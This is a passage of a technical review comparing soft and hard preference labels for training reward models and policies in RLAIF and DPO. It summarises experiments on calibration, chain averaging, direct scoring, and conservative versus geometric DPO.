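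| Method | Chains per pair | Labelled outcomes | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | One | None required | One chain's choice |
| Temperature scaling | One | A few hundred pairs | One chain's choice and differences in its final confidence |
| Averaging several chains | Several | None required | The choice and a rough estimate of its strength |
| Reading confidence from the reasoning | One | Enough to fit a small model | One chain's choice and signs of doubt in its text |

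Averaging the labels from several chains directly estimates the soft label that a single chain doesn't provide. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* defines this estimate as the average of M sampled hard labels. In the example where three-quarters of the chains favour A, averaging five chains gives a standard error of about 0.19. The average favours B about 10 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for one chain.

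Averaging five chains still produces many extreme labels. When the true average is near 0.75, all five chains favour A about 24 percent of the time, which gives a label of about 1. Adding one imaginary vote for each response would turn a 5 to 0 result into 6/7, or 0.86, with a finite target margin of 1.79.

The evidence that averaging improves the choices themselves is mixed. Bai and colleagues saw only a small gain in accuracy from averaging five chains. Lee and colleagues found that averaging several sampled chains lowered agreement with people. They don't explain why, but random sampling may have produced worse reasoning than the single chain they used otherwise. Their measure of agreement depends only on which response has the higher average probability, so it cannot show whether the probabilities became more useful.

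Averaging restores the feedback model's own uncertainty, but that uncertainty may predict its accuracy poorly. Repeated votes from Claude Sonnet 4, for example, were badly calibrated.

Computation was also a practical obstacle, since running five chains for each of Anthropic's 182,831 AI-labelled pairs would have meant 914,155 chains. If new prompts and responses are easy to generate, it may be better to run one chain on each of five different pairs than five chains on one pair. The reward model can average over similar pairs, and it is also trained on a wider range of responses. Running several chains per pair makes more sense when suitable prompts are scarce.

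Temperature scaling may add little to clamping once reasoning has pushed every probability close to 0 or 1. A temperature of 11.3 turns 0.99 into 0.6 and 0.01 into 0.4, as the narrow clamp does, but it turns 0.99998 into 0.72, while the clamp turns it into 0.6. This distinction helps only if verdicts at 0.99998 are right more often than verdicts at 0.99.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that judges giving structured answers had token probabilities above 0.999. With three Qwen3.5 models, a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 32 to 49 percent of the time. Temperature scaling would keep this ranking, so it would tend to give mistakes the larger margins.

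The probabilities needed for temperature scaling may also be missing. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examines a commercial interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. In Xu's test, the judge chose one side on 57 of the claims with conflicting evidence, and the verdict "conflicting" was never among those tokens. If the losing response's letter is also missing from the list, a developer cannot calculate the log-odds. The developer can still clamp the label, because that requires knowing only that the probability lies beyond the limit.

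**Reading confidence from the reasoning** uses text that the final probability leaves out. Qi and colleagues split a judge's reasoning into separate checks and measured whether they supported the final verdict, how clearly they favoured one side and how well they drew on the evidence. They combined these measurements into a confidence score using logistic regression, without another call to the judge. Correct verdicts scored higher than incorrect ones in 56 to 70 percent of comparisons for the Qwen3.5 models, and in 72 to 91 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on three public benchmarks. In these tasks, judges verified answers through a series of checks, so the method may work less well for preferences about tone or harm, where the reasoning has fewer distinct steps to compare.

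## Do soft labels lead to better reward models and better policies?

Soft labels have improved reward models in some experiments and made them worse in others, and few researchers have compared the resulting policies. A clean test for RLAIF would turn one feedback model's probabilities for one set of pairs into soft, thresholded, sampled and smoothed labels, then train a reward model on each set of labels and a policy against each reward model. No published study appears to have done all of this, although the literature is large and one may exist.

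The closest evidence on reward models is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues found soft labels better than sampled ones. But another reward model supplied those labels, and the result does not cover policies.

### Google's policies from soft labels

Lee and colleagues used soft labels for all their AI feedback and hard labels for all their human feedback. They chose soft labels because they were easy to produce and carried more information than a choice alone. Human evaluators either compared the finished policies with the model that training started from, or rated individual answers as harmless or harmful.

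| Measure | AI feedback, soft labels | Human feedback, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

Evaluators may favour longer answers, and both trained policies wrote summaries more than a fifth longer than the starting model's. To adjust for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length.

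The table compares two kinds of feedback that differ in both labeler and label type. Soft labels may have made up for weaker AI judgements, or made no difference. A policy trained on thresholded versions of the same AI labels would have helped to settle this, but neither the paper nor its appendices report one.

The labels were probably not equally soft in all three tasks either. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before judging, which usually leads a model to put nearly all the probability on one answer. So about four-fifths of the averaged labels for summaries were probably near 0 or 1. The rest were probably near 0.5, because the verdict changed with the order of the two summaries.

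For harmlessness, the feedback model was given two worked examples and answered immediately, so these labels were probably the softest. Harmlessness was also the only task where AI feedback clearly beat human feedback. But the task, the human data and the way the policies were scored also differed, so we can't confidently attribute the result to softer labels.

Lee and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they trained two summarization policies that differed only in the prompt given to the feedback model.

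| Prompt | Labels' agreement with people | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's wins over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief instructions, no reasoning | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
| Detailed instructions, written reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% |

(The two accuracy columns use different test pairs, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

The immediate verdicts, which were probably softer, produced the more accurate reward model but the worse policy. In a direct comparison, people preferred the other policy's summaries 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after adjusting for length. The prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the reasoning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of softness. It does show that a gain in reward-model accuracy, such as the one Liu and colleagues found, doesn't always lead to a better policy.

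Similarly, the human-feedback reward models were between 2.4 and 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the AI-feedback ones on held-out human choices, but their policies were no better. Lee and colleagues conclude that the way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

Soft labels should matter most when the feedback model is weak. In another run, Lee and colleagues replaced the large PaLM 2 labeler with the extra-small version, which is the same size as the policy. This labeler had a strong bias towards the response shown second. If it gives response B a probability of 0.95 when B comes second, and response A a probability of 0.90 when A comes second, then the two probabilities for A are 0.05 and 0.90, which average 0.475.

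A soft label of 0.475 barely affects the reward model, while a thresholded label would count the pair as a clear win for B. More than half of this labeler's verdicts may have been of this kind. The policy trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from the 71 percent achieved with the large labeler. Averaging the two orders and keeping the result soft may explain why such a biased labeler worked so well, but Lee and colleagues didn't train a thresholded version for comparison.

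### Soft labels for human choices

Two studies of human-style preference data measured how soft labels affected the policy, but both took the labels from reward models instead of a feedback model.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same human choices, in a different order each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. They call this average the preference strength. Its logistic function gives a soft label for the response that the human annotator chose. Three of their examples show how the labels behave:

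| User's request | Annotator's choice | Average margin | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one", over a full answer | −5.86 | 0.003 |
| Help with a running routine | One clarifying question over another | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal, over a reply that gives an address | 9.16 | 0.9999 |

Only the second of these labels is meaningfully soft. The last is practically a hard label, and the first is practically a hard label for the response the annotator rejected. The method therefore softens the labels for close comparisons and reverses choices that contradict the rest of the data.

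About a quarter of the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data had a negative average margin, making them candidates for reversal. As a check, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on 16 percent of pairs in the weakest group, 54 percent in the group nearest zero and 96 percent in the strongest.

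A simpler method that Wang and colleagues also tested helps separate the two jobs. It reverses the labels of the pairs with the lowest margins and keeps every label hard. They trained policies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with each method, and GPT-4 Turbo compared their answers with those of a policy trained on ordinary hard labels. Each measure used 100 prompts, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

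| Measure | Soft labels: wins and losses | Hard labels with reversals: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69 and 7 | 66 and 10 |
| Helpfulness | 24 and 16 | 20 and 20 |
| Summaries of familiar material | 64 and 28 | 53 and 42 |
| Summaries of unfamiliar material | 61 and 34 | 53 and 35 |

Reversing suspect labels improved harmlessness nearly as much as using soft labels did. The two methods were also close on general benchmarks. On MT-Bench, soft labels scored 6.32 and reversed labels 6.22, compared with 5.82 for ordinary labels. Soft labels look better for summaries, but each win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so even the gap between 64% and 53% could be due to chance. Still, soft labels were ahead on all four measures, so a small real advantage is plausible.

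A feedback model's soft label cannot reverse a wrong preference, because it always favours the response that the model rated higher. The earlier reversals relied on comparing each label with the pattern in many others. An ensemble of reward models could do the same for AI labels, provided the feedback model's mistakes are random. If the feedback model consistently prefers flattering answers, for instance, the ensemble will learn that preference too.

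The experiment also exposed a problem with testing on held-out labels. Ordinary hard-label training reached a higher peak accuracy than the corrected methods on the original human test labels, but not on test labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher peak to fitting noise. A comparison of soft and hard AI labels could be misleading in the same way if the test labels came from the feedback model that produced the training labels.

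Zhu and colleagues let the reward model soften its own labels as it learns. Their method, iterative data smoothing, begins with hard labels. After each pass through the data, it replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the reward model's current prediction. In their language-model experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. If the label is 1 and the reward model predicts 0.7, the new label is

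0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79.

The target margin drops from infinity to about 1.3. For common kinds of comparison, the reward model learns the right margin before its labels have changed much. For rare kinds, it learns slowly, and the label moves towards 0.5 before a chance vote can produce a huge margin.

To test the method, Zhu and colleagues labeled the pairs in Anthropic's data with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose preferences they treated as the ground truth. They trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and then trained a 125-million-parameter policy. The reward model's test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data with ordinary labels, but kept falling with smoothing.

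The policies differed in a similar way. Under the ordinary reward model, the true reward rose and then fell within a few thousand steps, the usual sign of over-optimisation, while under the smoothed one it kept rising. Both policies used the version of their reward model with the lowest validation loss, so overtraining of the ordinary reward model does not alone explain the difference.

This is the most direct evidence that softer labels can delay over-optimisation, although the models were very small by current standards. It provides little evidence about the information in a feedback model's probabilities, because the softened labels depend only on the original hard labels and on what the reward model learned from them. Label smoothing with a fixed constant might have worked just as well, but the main experiments do not include it.

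Smoothing also can't be repeated indefinitely without risk. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of the process, the only stable end point is a label of 0.5 and a margin of 0 for every pair. With enough passes, the reward model would score both responses in every pair equally. In practice, they found that returning to the best version of the reward model after each pass helped.

### When hard labels did better

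The clearest result favoring hard labels comes from mathematics. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. To label a step, the researchers had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point. The soft label was the share of attempts that reached the correct answer. The hard label was 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if all eight failed.

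In a first trial, soft and hard labels produced reward models that performed similarly. When the reward model picked the best of eight solutions, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 65.5 percent with hard labels and 64.4 percent with soft ones. Both models scored 40.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution.

Zhang and colleagues then built a set of 3 million examples and had a second language model check the solutions step by step. They kept the 1.5 million examples in which both methods located the mistake in the same place. Before this filtering, hard and soft labels again gave similar results, which they attribute to noise. After filtering, hard labels were substantially better on both kinds of test.

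Suppose a step is correct but the problem is difficult, and three of the eight attempts succeed. The soft label is 0.375, which would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of solving the problem but is badly wrong as a label for whether the step is correct. The hard label is 1, which is right. Zhang and colleagues offer the same explanation and add that eight attempts give only a rough estimate. In this example, the standard error is about 0.17.

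The usual threshold of 0.5 would have turned 0.375 into 0, so it isn't enough for a label to be hard. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more and more of the eight attempts to succeed, and the reward models got steadily worse. Counting a single success as proof of a correct step worked best, because the soft label usually errs in a known direction. (It still fails sometimes. If the true chance of finishing from a correct step is 25 percent, all eight attempts fail 10 percent of the time.)

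The comparison does not isolate the effect of label type. The filter kept examples in which the hard labels agreed with a second opinion, so it probably made the hard labels more accurate without fixing fractions like 0.375. The soft and hard models also used different loss functions, squared error and cross-entropy. Still, a similar failure can occur in RLAIF. The developer needs to know whether a response is correct, but a feedback model's probability may reflect how appealing it is, and a soft label passes on that mismatch in full.

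Soft labels can also take effort that should go into labeling more prompts. Li and colleagues compared ten votes per prompt with single votes on more prompts, but the training methods differed too. They then used the reward based on the Brier score for both kinds of label with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, and single votes on more prompts still did better. The experiment trained a judge rather than a reward model, but the tradeoff applies to both.

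### Expected scores as rewards

A feedback model can also reward the policy directly, with no reward model in between. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF. After each response, the feedback model receives a request for a score from 1 to 10. Software reads the probability of each of the ten scores, normalises them so that they sum to 1, and computes the expected score:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

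Suppose one response has a 50 percent probability of a 7, 30 percent of an 8 and 20 percent of a 9, so its expected score is 7.7. Another has a 50 percent probability of a 7, 30 percent of a 6 and 20 percent of a 5, so its expected score is 6.3. The most likely score is 7 for both, so rewarding a policy with that score would not train it to prefer either response.

Before training, d-RLAIF rescales the expected score to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, 7.7 becomes 0.49 and 6.3 becomes 0.18. The rewards for two responses can therefore differ by at most 2, however confident the feedback model is, whereas the difference has no fixed limit under a reward model trained on hard labels.

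Lee and colleagues compared d-RLAIF with ordinary RLAIF on summaries, using the extra-small PaLM 2 model as the source of feedback in both cases.

| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| d-RLAIF over the starting model | 74% | 65% |
| Same-size RLAIF over the starting model | 68% | 59% |
| d-RLAIF over same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% |

In helpful dialogue, d-RLAIF won 66 percent of comparisons with the starting model. The starting model also provided the feedback, so the policy improved by learning from the judgements of the model it was trained from.

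Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage. Training a reward model to imitate the feedback model loses some information, and the reward model becomes outdated because it learned from responses that the policy wrote before training. Position bias seems at least as likely a reason. The extra-small model had a severe position bias when it compared pairs, but this bias can't arise when it scores a single response.

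Both methods used probabilities, so none of these reasons is about soft labels themselves. Measuring what the expected score contributes would require training another policy on the most likely score instead, and Lee and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Does a better-calibrated reward train a better policy?

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether better probabilities improve the policy, holding most other factors constant. They used mathematics problems, where an answer key shows how often the reward is right. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the reward model they recommend.

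Agnihotri and Kapoor call that reward model a decision model. It starts from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and adds a trained output layer. Given a problem, a solution and a list of options, it assigns each option a probability without writing any text. Here the question was whether the final answer was correct. They averaged the probability over both orders of the options, then applied Platt scaling, fitted on 1,024 solutions by other models. They used the result as the reward, which never depended on the answer key.

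The main comparison was with the original Qwen model as a judge, using the probabilities of its answer tokens. It had the same prompt, averaging and type of Platt scaling, so both rewards were soft and had already been through a calibration step.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used each reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. They tested each policy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, sampling four answers per problem.

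| Reward | Accuracy | Problems with at least one correct answer in four |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% |
| Answer-token probabilities | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% |

During training, the decision model was much better calibrated than the ordinary judge. Over the 25,600 solutions in each run, its expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge, and its Brier score was 0.077, compared with 0.106. But the policy trained with it was only 1.3 points more accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.5 to 3.1, so the true difference could be zero. The ordinary judge alone achieved almost three-quarters of the improvement.

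Agnihotri and Kapoor call the comparison between the two policies unresolved, and their halfway results support that caution. Halfway through training, the ordinary judge's policy scored 74.8 percent and the decision model's policy scored 73.9. When they retested the same version of the decision model's policy, it scored 74.85. They also ran each kind of training only once.

The training method helps explain why calibration mattered so little. The study used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which the policy generated eight solutions to each problem. The update for each solution depends on its reward minus the group's average reward, so an error that lowers every reward for a problem by the same amount has no effect. For a group of two, for example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 give differences of +0.1 and −0.1, and so do rewards of 0.7 and 0.5.

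Some of the ordinary judge's miscalibration may have been harmless in this way. On average, its rewards were 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true accuracy, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for the decision model. GRPO needs a reward that ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. When only one of a problem's eight solutions was correct, the decision model gave it the highest reward 59.3 percent of the time, and the ordinary judge 52.3 percent. That is a real advantage, but in 57 percent of groups the eight solutions were all correct or all wrong, so there were no correct solutions to rank above incorrect ones.

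Calibration may not account for even the 1.3-point gain. When Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted new output layers to the internal states of both models, the original Qwen model remained well behind the decision model on three of four benchmarks. The decision model's additional training had apparently improved its judgement as well as its probabilities.

No soft reward beat the answer key, which is in effect a perfectly accurate hard label. This is expected when every answer is either right or wrong. The more relevant hard reward for RLAIF would be the decision model's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1. The study didn't test that reward, so the results don't establish whether the policy benefited from the probabilities or only from the verdicts.

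#### Harder problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared hard rewards with graded ones. If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, an answer key gives each a 0, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. They therefore asked the decision model which step contained the first error, and gave wrong solutions partial credit for the steps before it.

For example, suppose that in a five-step solution the decision model gives a probability of 0.1 to there being no error, 0.3 to a first error in step 2 and 0.6 to one in step 4. The expected share of sound steps is

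0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/5 + 0.6 × 3/5 = 0.52.

Half of this, 0.26, is the reward for the solution if its final answer is wrong. A correct answer gets 1.

They trained new policies for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The policy trained with partial credit scored 75.7 percent on MATH500, and the one trained with the answer key alone scored 75.3 percent. The difference is well within chance (interval −1.3 to 2.1 points), even though 42 to 51 percent of the groups had no correct answer and so provided no training signal under the answer key alone.

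A policy trained with the decision model's rewards, without the answer key, scored 74.1 percent. The model's probabilities had been slightly too low on the full set of problems, but they were too high on the hard ones, averaging 0.28 when only 17 percent of the solutions were correct. Its rewards, including partial credit for steps, averaged 0.73 for correct solutions and 0.41 for wrong ones, a gap less than a third as large as the answer key's. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the model on about a hundred hard problems, but they have not yet trained a policy that way.

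Calibration also transferred poorly to other subjects for the ordinary judge. Platt scaling fitted on mathematics worsened the judge's calibration on all four other kinds of task tested, including instruction following, where expected calibration error rose from 0.199 to 0.300. The same procedure improved the decision model's calibration on all four, though the model remained overconfident about computer code.

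The decision model may not be the best choice for preferences. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, an ordinary reward model trained on 26 million such pairs gave better probabilities after calibration. Its Brier scores were 0.079 and 0.153, compared with 0.160 and 0.214 for the decision model. Agnihotri and Kapoor have not yet trained a policy against that reward model, or on any task outside mathematics.

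## What happens when the policy is trained on the labels directly?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and reported that it matched or beat existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling at the time to build open versions of RLHF. DPO made this kind of research accessible to them.

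With no reward model in between, changing the labels affects the policy directly, which makes their effect easier to isolate in experiments. But the policy's probabilities must then both represent how strong each preference is and produce good text.

### The policy as its own reward model

The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(d / β), where d is the margin between their rewards. DPO uses this formula backwards. It treats the policy as if it were already the best one for some reward, and works out which margin would explain the change in its odds:

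d = β × log(new odds / old odds).

Each response therefore has an implied reward. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives it as β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives A a log-probability of −50 and B one of −48. After some training, the policy gives them −46 and −54. A has gained 4 and B has lost 6, so the implied margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the implied preference for A is σ(1), or 0.73. DPO uses the usual hard-label loss, −log σ(d), where d is this margin. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps raising the odds of the preferred response.

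The implied margin depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the log-probabilities had fallen to −55 and −63, the margin would still be 1, even though the policy had become less likely to write either response. The lost probability goes to other text, including responses that nobody has compared. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy gets a score for whatever it writes.

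### A soft label as a target or as a weight

There are two main ways to put a soft label into DPO. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the label as a target, with the same cross-entropy loss as a reward model trained on soft labels. Geometric DPO, which Hiroki Furuta and colleagues introduced in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, uses the label as a weight on the margin.

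In the formulas below, A is the response the feedback model prefers, so its label q is between 0.5 and 1. Each training step raises A's log-probability relative to B's in proportion to β times the gradient weight.

| Method | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(d) | 1 − σ(d) |
| Conservative DPO | −[q log σ(d) + (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))] | q − σ(d) |
| Geometric DPO | −log σ((2q − 1)d) | (2q − 1)(1 − σ((2q − 1)d)) |

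The factor 2q − 1 comes from a geometric average. Furuta and colleagues replace A's probability with P(A)^q × P(B)^(1 − q), and B's with P(A)^(1 − q) × P(B)^q. The difference between the log probabilities is then the original difference multiplied by q − (1 − q), which is 2q − 1. The factor is 1 for a hard label and 0 for a label of 0.5.

The methods behave very differently on a weak preference and quite similarly on a strong one:

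| Soft label | Implied preference | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A policy can easily reach an implied preference of 0.8 on a pair labelled 0.55. It may have learned from other pairs that detailed answers win, and A may be slightly more detailed than B. Conservative DPO then lowers A's odds until the implied preference is back at 0.55. Geometric DPO nearly ignores the pair, whatever the policy has learned elsewhere. (An implied preference of 0.5 means that the policy has kept the starting model's odds. The two responses need not be equally likely.)

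Geometric DPO still lets the margin on a weak preference grow without limit, though more slowly, because its weight stays positive for any label above 0.5. A label used as a weight does not need to be as well calibrated as one used as a target. Suppose a response that wins 61 percent of the time is labeled 0.98. As a target, that label makes the margin 8.7 times too large. In geometric DPO, it produces a weight of 0.96 instead of 0.22, which is 4.4 times too large but no worse than the weight from a hard label.

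If written reasoning has pushed every label to nearly 1 and the developer clamps them all to 0.6, the factor 2q − 1 in geometric DPO is 0.2 for every pair. The loss is then exactly that of DPO with hard labels and a β one-fifth as large. The clamp therefore lets the policy move further from the starting model and does not cap the margin, whereas in conservative DPO it caps the margin at 0.405.

### One labeler, three losses

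Furuta and colleagues compared soft and thresholded labels made from the same probabilities, a comparison missing from the research on separate reward models. They had a large PaLM 2 model compare the responses in each pair in both orders, then averaged its probabilities. Conservative and geometric DPO used these averages as soft labels, while ordinary DPO used hard labels made by thresholding them at 0.5. The policy in the main experiments was the extra-small PaLM 2.

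The researchers wanted many moderate labels, so they built new pairs. For summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they paired the better of the two original responses with a new one from the large version of PaLM 2. They also used Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday goals such as seeing a movie, in which a human-written plan is paired with one from PaLM 2. A "skewed" version of Plasma Plan excludes labels of 0.8 and above, and a "stairs" version has more weak preferences than strong ones.

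The table shows how often each policy's response beat one from GPT-4.

| Dataset | Starting model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 24.5% | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, stairs | 24.5% | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
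| Reddit summaries | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |

On Plasma Plan, using the soft labels as weights gave the best policy, while using the same labels as targets gave by far the worst. On the other three datasets, conservative DPO scored within two points of ordinary DPO.

Much of the 30-point gap on Plasma Plan comes from how the researchers counted wins. The judge was the same large PaLM 2 model that had labelled the training pairs, and a response won if its averaged probability was at least 0.5. The probabilities averaged 54.3 percent for DPO, 45.5 percent for conservative DPO and 55.9 percent for geometric DPO. The judge therefore showed little preference overall, and counting wins with the cutoff turned a gap of 9 points into one of 30. The gap was smaller when the competing plans came from PaLM 2 instead of GPT-4, with conservative DPO winning 76.0 percent of comparisons and ordinary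 DPO 83.2 percent.

The judge also chose which version of each policy to test, from the last four saved before responses began to exceed the length limit. This training evidently led to long responses, and the win rates are not adjusted for length. The paper prints plans from all three policies for two goals. Conservative DPO's plans had 3 and 6 steps, ordinary DPO's had 6 and 8, and geometric DPO's had 7 and 11. Two examples are weak evidence, but a judge that favored thorough plans could produce the same ranking. In a separate check, the judge agreed with people on 81.3 percent of 861 pairs of plans.

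Furuta and colleagues trained each policy only once, but the ranking on Plasma Plan is probably not due to chance. They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma models at 2 and 7 billion parameters, on all three versions of the dataset. Geometric DPO came first and conservative DPO last in all nine comparisons against PaLM 2's plans, including the three with the original PaLM 2 policies.

The soft labels gave little protection against noise. When the researchers reversed 30 percent of the labels on Plasma Plan, DPO's win rate against PaLM 2 fell by 3.6 points, geometric DPO's by 4.4 and conservative DPO's by 5.3. Geometric DPO still had the highest win rate, but it also had the highest before the labels were reversed.

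Soft targets did better with identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses squared error instead of a logistic loss, so even a hard label has a finite target margin, 1/(2β). Conservative IPO shrinks this margin to (2q − 1)/(2β), a tenth as much for a label of 0.55. Its win rate against GPT-4 was higher than IPO's on Anthropic Harmless (44.8 to 43.4 percent) and on the skewed Plasma Plan (28.7 to 24.9), but lower on the other four datasets. Neither win is very convincing. The first is small enough to be chance, and it reversed when the researchers used Anthropic's original pairs (26.2 to 28.6). On the skewed data, IPO had barely improved on the starting model. Geometric IPO beat both methods on all six datasets.

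### A better fit and worse text

Conservative DPO produced the worst plans but predicted preferences most accurately on average. Furuta and colleagues used each Plasma Plan policy as a reward model, checking whether its implied margin favoured the response that the labeler preferred. DPO was correct on 94.0 percent of pairs like those in training, but on only 61.6 percent when PaLM 2's plans were paired with GPT-4's and 66.3 percent when they were paired with GPT-3.5's. On these unfamiliar pairs, geometric DPO's accuracy was between that of DPO and conservative DPO.

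The researchers say this happens because fitting preferences and writing text are different objectives. They illustrated this with an artificial problem of 100 possible actions and a reward that changes linearly across them. The 500,000 training examples clustered around two actions, one of which had a low reward. They fitted a reward with each of the three losses and calculated the best policy for it, which multiplies each action's frequency in the data by e^reward. The conservative loss recovered the preferences accurately, but the policy's most likely action was still poor. With the other two losses, the policy moved towards the better actions.

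Suppose the starting model writes a mediocre response 60 percent of the time and a better one 10 percent of the time, and the feedback model gives the better one a probability of 0.75. With β = 1, an accurate margin multiplies the odds of the better response against the mediocre one by 3, from 10:60 to 30:60. The policy improves, but Furuta and colleagues tested their policies at temperature 0, where this one would still write the mediocre response every time.

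The penalty in this example is too strong. With β = 0.5, the same accurate label multiplies the odds by 9, to 90:60, and the better response becomes the most likely. Hard labels achieve this by exaggerating the preference, but a developer could instead lower β and leave the labels unchanged.

That may apply to the language models too. With β = 0.1 and a label of 0.8, conservative DPO stops once the log-odds have changed by 13.9, while the other two losses continue to change them. Spread evenly over two plans of 100 tokens each, a change of 13.9 alters the probability of a typical token by about 7 percent, which may hardly affect what the policy writes at temperature 0.

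Lowering β to 0.03 would have raised the target to 46. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for DPO and geometric DPO, and chose 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for geometric DPO. They report no search for conservative DPO, which ran at 0.1. The larger β also made geometric DPO's updates at the start of training larger than its weights suggest. They were larger than DPO's for every pair with a label above 0.67 and smaller for the rest, so geometric DPO worked partly as a filter for clear preferences.

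### The labels in standard datasets

The large differences appeared on pairs that the researchers had built to produce moderate labels. They built these pairs because PaLM 2's labels for the original ones were concentrated between 0.95 and 1. For labels that close to 1, the choice between soft and hard labels matters little until late in training, since at the start a label of 0.97 gives a gradient weight of 0.47 and a hard label gives 0.5. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that the DPO and conservative DPO losses roughly agree when the soft label is close to 1.

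The histograms in the appendix show a second cluster of labels between 0.50 and 0.55. Nearly all the labels for summaries and helpfulness fell into one of the two clusters, while the harmlessness labels were more spread out.

Written reasoning and position bias would produce this pattern, as they probably did in Lee and colleagues' labels. Furuta and colleagues took their labelling prompts for these datasets from that study, and only the harmlessness prompt calls for an immediate answer. They don't link the prompts to the pattern, but if the link is right, the shortage of moderate labels is due more to the prompts than to the responses.

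On the original pairs, conservative DPO roughly tied with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 was 33.2 percent on harmlessness (32.7 for DPO), 16.2 percent on helpfulness (17.9 for DPO), and 5.4 percent on summaries (6.7 for DPO). The tie is a little surprising because many labels are near 0.5, where a soft label has almost no weight and a hard label has full weight. Perhaps thresholding labels so close to 0.5 gives nearly random hard labels, and most of their effects cancel out over thousands of pairs.

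### Has anyone confirmed the result?

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, found that policies trained on soft targets with the conservative DPO loss gave better responses than policies trained with ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues computed each label from separate scores for the two responses, multiplying the difference by a constant and passing it through the logistic function. The scores were GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 10 in the UltraFeedback dataset and Reddit users' votes in SHP. The researchers tested the policies on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10.

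| Policy and training data | Starting model | DPO | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GPT-4 ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, GPT-4 ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

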